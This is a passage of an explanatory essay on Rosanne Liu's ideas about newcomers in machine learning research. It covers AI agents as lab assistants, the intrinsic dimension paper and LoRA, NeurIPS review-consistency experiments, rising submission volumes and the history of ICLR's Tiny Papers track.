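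One day of that use is worth about as much as an ML Collective member's credits for a year, but the two are different kinds of spending. The OpenAI figure is based on the prices customers pay to use finished models, which may be well above what that use costs the company. ML Collective's credits pay for the processors on which members run their own experiments, and OpenAI's researchers have those in addition to their agents. The two figures are also more than two years apart.

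Falling prices help the poorer side more than you would expect from the size of the gap. Roodman (2026) estimated in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A member with a few hundred dollars can now buy help that nobody could have bought at any price when Liu gave her interview. But the estimate covers only the cost of using models, and a researcher who wants to train a large one still needs a great many processors.

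### Beginners as lab heads

Liu anticipated some of this at the Indaba in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. She returned to her chart of the six skills a researcher needs and showed "AI assistance" filling part of the gap between a person's skills and those the field demands. In this future, which she labelled "the optimistic version", beginners would take ownership of projects much sooner. They would act as a lab manager or principal investigator (PI), the head of a research group, "from very early on".

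Part of that forecast has come true, at least for professionals. The Rundown AI reported that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average, which is much like managing a small lab. OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

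Outside the company labs, the change looks more modest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists often asked AI what to investigate, but for a specific research question they usually supplied the idea and had AI refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of requests, more often when the task needed more expertise. These were working academics, so the study can't show whether a newcomer without a lab could do the same.

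A lab head mostly judges other people's work, and Liu holds that people acquire judgement by doing research and hearing what is wrong with it. This creates a difficulty for her theory, because a beginner who starts out managing agents may skip the research that would teach them how to manage. The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", which they could recognise because they had done such work themselves. But an AI system can also act as the missing discriminator, commenting on a plot at any hour. For an unaffiliated researcher, that feedback may be more useful than the help with the work.

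Liu also advised the Indaba audience to work on what others "couldn't afford to work on", since newcomers have nothing to lose. She suggested improving pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and finding alternatives to the standard training objectives and recipes. By "afford" she seems to have meant career risk, since an established researcher with a reputation to protect may avoid an odd idea that will probably fail. But pre-training is also among the most expensive things to study, and a grant of $2,000 limits a newcomer to small models, whose results may not hold for large ones. Company labs work on pre-training too. OpenAI's researchers told their interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

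Her second suggestion suits a small budget much better. Machine learning is full of tricks that work for reasons nobody has had time to find out, and a newcomer could study one of them properly. In 2020 she wished for papers that take a single familiar technique, try it in every conceivable setting, and leave the field understanding it "1% more". In 2024 she admitted that curious questions were getting harder to find because researchers suspect that bigger models will solve them, but she said that understanding has no ceiling. Her intrinsic dimension paper began with a question of this kind.

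## How does she think papers should be published and judged?

When Weights & Biases asked Liu which of her papers made her proudest, she picked the one on intrinsic dimension, which is also the clearest example of what she wants from published research. Good scientific work, she said, should be "inspirational rather than intimidating". Its authors show what they tried and why, so that people working on something else can use their reasoning.

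### Intrinsic dimension as a model paper

The figure of about 750 for handwritten digits came from adjusting a short list of numbers through a fixed random matrix. The randomness matters because anyone who has already trained a network can draw a straight line from its starting point to its final state, and moving along that line takes only one number. If researchers could choose their directions this way, every problem would have a dimension of one and the measurement would be useless. With random directions, the count reflects how hard the problem is for that network.

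Liu and her co-authors varied the network and the task to see what changed the number. Switching to a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, cut it sharply. She roughly estimated that small colour photographs were ten times as hard as digits. The team could also compare a simple game with an image problem on the same scale, though she warned that this wasn't a strict comparison because the networks differed. The ablation studies she wants from other authors also change one thing and measure the effect.

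The method didn't speed up training, because the team had to train the network again for every length of list they tried. Its influence came later, through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large matrix of trained weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. LoRA trains both, whereas Liu's random matrix stayed fixed. She told the Super Data Science Podcast that LoRA's creators had cited her paper as motivation, but she didn't know whether they used the same idea. Her paper showed that training could succeed in a small space, and LoRA's creators found a practical way to do it.

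One famous successor doesn't prove that following curiosity works, since we rarely hear about the curious questions that led nowhere. In the same interview, Liu gave an argument that doesn't depend on success stories. She said researchers should ask whether someone else would do the work if they didn't. Plenty of people will compete for the top of a leaderboard, where the goal is clear and the tools already exist, so one more competitor adds little. This is good advice for choosing a topic, but reviewers may still reject the paper.

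### How much of acceptance is luck?

Liu ran into this with "What Does a Platypus Look Like?". She and her co-authors had a language model write descriptions of animals and objects, then gave the descriptions to an image classifier, which got better at naming things in pictures. She recalled hearing the same doubt at every venue, "You're just prompting." The paper was eventually accepted, and prompting is now an ordinary part of research.

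In the 2020 interview, she described papers that two conferences rejected before a third accepted them unchanged. Such anecdotes can't show how much luck matters in general, but NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending many papers to two separate sets of reviewers.

The first time was in 2014, and the two programme chairs later analysed the results in full (Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees judge them. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with over five times as many papers, and didn't tell the committees that any paper had a duplicate. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the two years:

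| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from chance alone | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Acceptance depends partly on chance, but some papers are much more likely to get in than others. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper it rejected. If the committees had chosen at random, both figures would have been about 23%.

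In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, the independent researchers Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) fitted a simulation to the NeurIPS results to estimate how a paper's chance of acceptance varies with its quality. By quality they mean whatever all readers' judgements of a paper have in common. In their model, luck matters most to good papers that aren't outstanding. A paper in the top 0.5% gets in 98% of the time, and one in the bottom half 5% of the time. A paper that ranks between the top 10% and the top 25% gets in only 51% of the time, although it ranks high enough to be among the quarter accepted.

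Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. When the 2021 chairs asked the people in charge of the split decisions what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases one committee had made a mistake, missing an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had caught.

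Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether scores had predicted citations seven years later. They found no significant relationship among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, lower scores went with fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. They also warned against making consistency the goal, because two committees that both picked papers by counting references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Where errors are unavoidable, some variation can stop committees from rejecting the same type of paper every time, so an unconventional researcher might prefer random decisions to consistently biased ones.

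But the lottery favours people who can enter more often. A paper with an even chance at each conference has a seven in eight chance of getting in within three attempts, provided its authors can keep resubmitting. A lab with ten submissions can expect its good and bad luck to roughly balance, while someone with one paper, written on weekends, may give up after the first rejection.

### Has growth made reviewing worse?

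Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold. Submissions have grown a great deal since then. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, 30,709 in 2026. *Rejoinder* (2026) reports 26,600 valid submissions to ICML in 2026. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, put ICLR's 2027 total at 60,000, about three times the previous year's.

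In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs wrote that growth makes reviewing noisier, partly because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers. They also saw reviewers raise their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stay silent or critical in private.

The chairs of ICLR (2026) used software to flag reviews that seemed entirely AI-written, and rejected papers that cited publications that don't exist. Then someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers, and people then reported threats and attempted collusion. The chairs reset every score to what it was before the authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair. They later reported that acceptance decisions had followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

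*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) notes reasons to doubt that reviewing is getting worse and proposes automatic measures of how substantive, useful and well-grounded reviews are. These measures could detect careless reviews, but careful reviewers may still disagree about a paper. NeurIPS has not run its two-committee test since 2021, so it's unclear whether luck now matters more.

### Posting the paper anyway

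Liu advised putting good work on arXiv and not worrying about acceptance. The conference chairs who measured how random acceptance is partly agree with her. Cortes and Lawrence want the field to rely less on top conference papers when assessing researchers. Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors not to let rejection discourage them too much, since over a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

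Skipping review has a disadvantage for unaffiliated researchers, though, because arXiv's readers can see who wrote a paper and conference reviewers aren't supposed to know. Citations, which Liu expected employers to turn to next, may be even worse for unaffiliated researchers, since prestige brought an advantage in Way and colleagues' study. arXiv may also require first-time authors to get an endorsement, which is a small form of gatekeeping. Liu admitted to Weights & Biases that she trusted peer-reviewed papers slightly more than ones that were only on arXiv.

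She suggested another filter, the many reading groups and YouTube channels that pick papers to discuss. Each has its own taste, but she thought their combined choices gave a fair picture of quality. Her own group looks for obscure papers, which helps a few people a great deal, but it covers one paper a week, so it can't replace a conference.

Her claim that one accepted paper no longer secures a job is plausible, because so many people now have an accepted paper. But acceptance still matters. When ICLR's chairs explained their policies for 2027, they listed jobs, tenure and grants among the decisions that peer review helps institutions make.

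Liu also said that if most Americans published one paper in their lives, they might believe in science more, because they would have learned how much checking it takes to support a single statement. She called this a "weird argument" and a dream, and she gave no evidence for it. Published authors probably do trust science more than most people, but many of them trusted it before they started. Publishing could also lower trust in science, since an author whose paper is rejected twice and then accepted unchanged learns how arbitrary the system can be. A survey of first-time authors before and after they publish would be a reasonable test.

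### Tiny Papers

As a DEI chair of ICLR 2023, Liu launched Tiny Papers with Krystal Maughan and Thomas Burns. The track took papers with at most two pages of main text, which could test a simple new idea, follow up a published experiment or offer a new perspective on someone else's paper. ICLR's *Call for Tiny Papers, a DEI initiative* told reviewers to ask whether the work was clear, correct and reproducible. The work didn't have to be novel or significant, or beat a benchmark, so reviewers could skip the questions on which their tastes differ most.

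The first or last author had to belong to an underrepresented minority (URM). Authors declared this themselves and didn't have to say how they qualified. The organisers, who said they were following the principles of affirmative action, announced the track on 23 January and closed submissions on 28 February. According to ICLR, 580 people submitted 219 papers, and 173 reviewers and 42 area chairs made sure that each got at least three reviews. In place of "accept" or "reject", there were four decisions:

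- invite to present (notable)
- invite to present
- invite to archive
- invite to revise

Fifty-eight papers fell into the last group, and 34 of them were archived after revision. The organisers archived 194 papers in total, or 88.6%, and DBLP, a public index of computer science publications, lists them under a separate Tiny Papers label. An ordinary conference would probably have rejected most of the 34 and left their authors to start again elsewhere.

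ICLR's pages give different figures for how many papers were invited to the showcase in Kigali. The organisers wrote in their retrospective that they had invited 86, but Maughan, Burns and Liu (2023), in *Tiny Papers Showcase Day (a DEI initiative)*, listed only 14 oral and 13 poster presentations. Perhaps only 27 of the 86 teams accepted, though that would not explain why both pages describe their figure as the number invited. Invited papers would make up 39% of submissions if there were 86, but only 12% if there were 27.

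The track returned in 2024 with the same author rule and criteria (ICLR's *Call for Tiny Papers 2024, a DEI initiative*). Maughan and Burns became its dedicated chairs, and Liu stayed on as a DEI chair. They moved the deadlines earlier and shared reviewers with ICLR's blog post track. In 2025, after Liu's term, ICLR closed the separate track and asked its workshops to take short papers instead, because it said workshops already served much the same purpose (ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*). Each workshop could set its own rules, and one on human-AI co-evolution kept the two-page limit and the author condition in its *Tiny Papers Track*. Beginners now had to find a workshop that covered their topic and accepted short papers, though its audience would know the subject. ICLR kept the blog post track separate in its 2026 *Call For Blogposts*.

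### Objections to Tiny Papers

The stronger objection to the author condition is that it excludes almost nobody, rather than that it excludes people for who they are. The qualifying traits included being under 30 or over 50, being non-White and never having submitted to a similar conference, so a 28-year-old doctoral student at a rich university qualified on age alone. Unaffiliated researchers also qualified, but the rule gave them no priority over that student. This did little harm while the track accepted nearly everyone, because the student wasn't taking anyone's place. It would matter much more if places were scarce.

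A track that accepts nearly everyone has a different problem, because an employer learns very little from an acceptance. Reviewers could agree often simply because they rejected so few papers. Two committees that each accepted 88.6% of papers at random would still agree about 80% of the time. The organisers could fairly reply that they wanted to mark a beginner's progress, and that the separate label kept people from mistaking a tiny paper for a full one. ICLR also defended the format by listing famous short papers, including Watson and Crick's on the structure of DNA. These examples show that two pages can be enough for a great result, but this is survivorship bias again, because the list leaves out the forgettable short papers.

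The most probing criticism, Lockwood's *In Defense of the Paper* (2021), came before the track existed. Lockwood argued that new publishing formats leave bad incentives in place. Employers and funders count papers, so researchers slice their work into the smallest publishable pieces. Authors also supply record scores and impressive mathematics, whether or not they help, because reviewers reward them. He also argued that a plain paper is the easiest format for an outsider, since interactive articles and videos require extra skills that big labs can more easily afford.

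His point about skills doesn't count against Tiny Papers, which asked for less writing and no web design. The track also didn't require novelty or benchmark records, which removed one of the incentives he disliked, at least within the track. His point about counting is harder to answer, because a two-page paper can contain only a very small amount of research. ICLR discouraged double counting by telling authors that a longer version would probably need new material to be submitted elsewhere. But it also told them that a published Tiny Paper would help an application for a travel grant, so the track gave beginners a credential within the old system.

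Lockwood and Liu both dislike the race for papers and records, but they differ over who has to change. Liu asks researchers to adjust their own "reward system" and work for the love of science. Lockwood thinks that people who split their work into several papers are responding rationally to what employers reward, so he would have employers change first. His view fits better with Liu's hope of helping people into careers, because a newcomer has to care about what employers count.

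The retrospective on the 2023 track doesn't cover anything after the conference, so it doesn't show whether the 580 authors went on to publish full papers. Anyone could check, because their names and papers are public.

### Newcomers after the flood

For its 2026 conference, ICLR still encouraged papers from newcomers, and did not require teams to supply a reviewer if they had nobody qualified. For 2027, each author may submit at most one paper from a team in which nobody has published at a major machine learning venue. If an author exceeds the limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has a similar rule in its *2027 Author Guidelines*.

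ICLR's chairs say they don't want to "gate-keep based on academic qualifications". About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But in a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule saves only about 4% of reviewing hours, and the newest authors lead 76% of the papers it blocks, though they make up 29% of all authors. The simulation assumes, though, that newcomers are as able as everyone else on average, which is hard to reconcile with ICLR's acceptance figures.

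This rule doesn't hurt someone with a single paper, and may help them if reviewers have more time. Someone with two papers needs an established co-author on one of them, which again rewards the well connected. The rule also changes how mentors can help, because only a co-author can exempt a paper from the limit, whereas Liu has said she would rather appear in people's acknowledgements than among their co-authors.

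Natural language processing has gone further. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service, reports in *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record. Since October, authors have had to supply a qualified reviewer or chair with each paper. Papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, which decides only whether they get reviewed. The service also plans a mentorship scheme for people who don't yet qualify.

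All this makes a track like Tiny Papers harder to run. ICLR's chairs complain of "paper-shaped objects" that people generate with AI and can't verify, and a two-page paper that has to be clear but not novel would be especially easy to generate. TMLR, a journal whose reviewing philosophy helped inspire the track, has introduced annual quotas for authors. In September 2026 one of its editors-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for rejection, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

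That conversation suggests that asking researchers to explain their work is a fairer test than looking at their publication record, because an unaffiliated researcher who did the work can explain it. STOC has added a video requirement for 2027 with this in mind, though it has also capped submissions at five per author. In 2023, ICLR asked Tiny Papers presenters for recordings, but only so that people who weren't in Kigali could watch.
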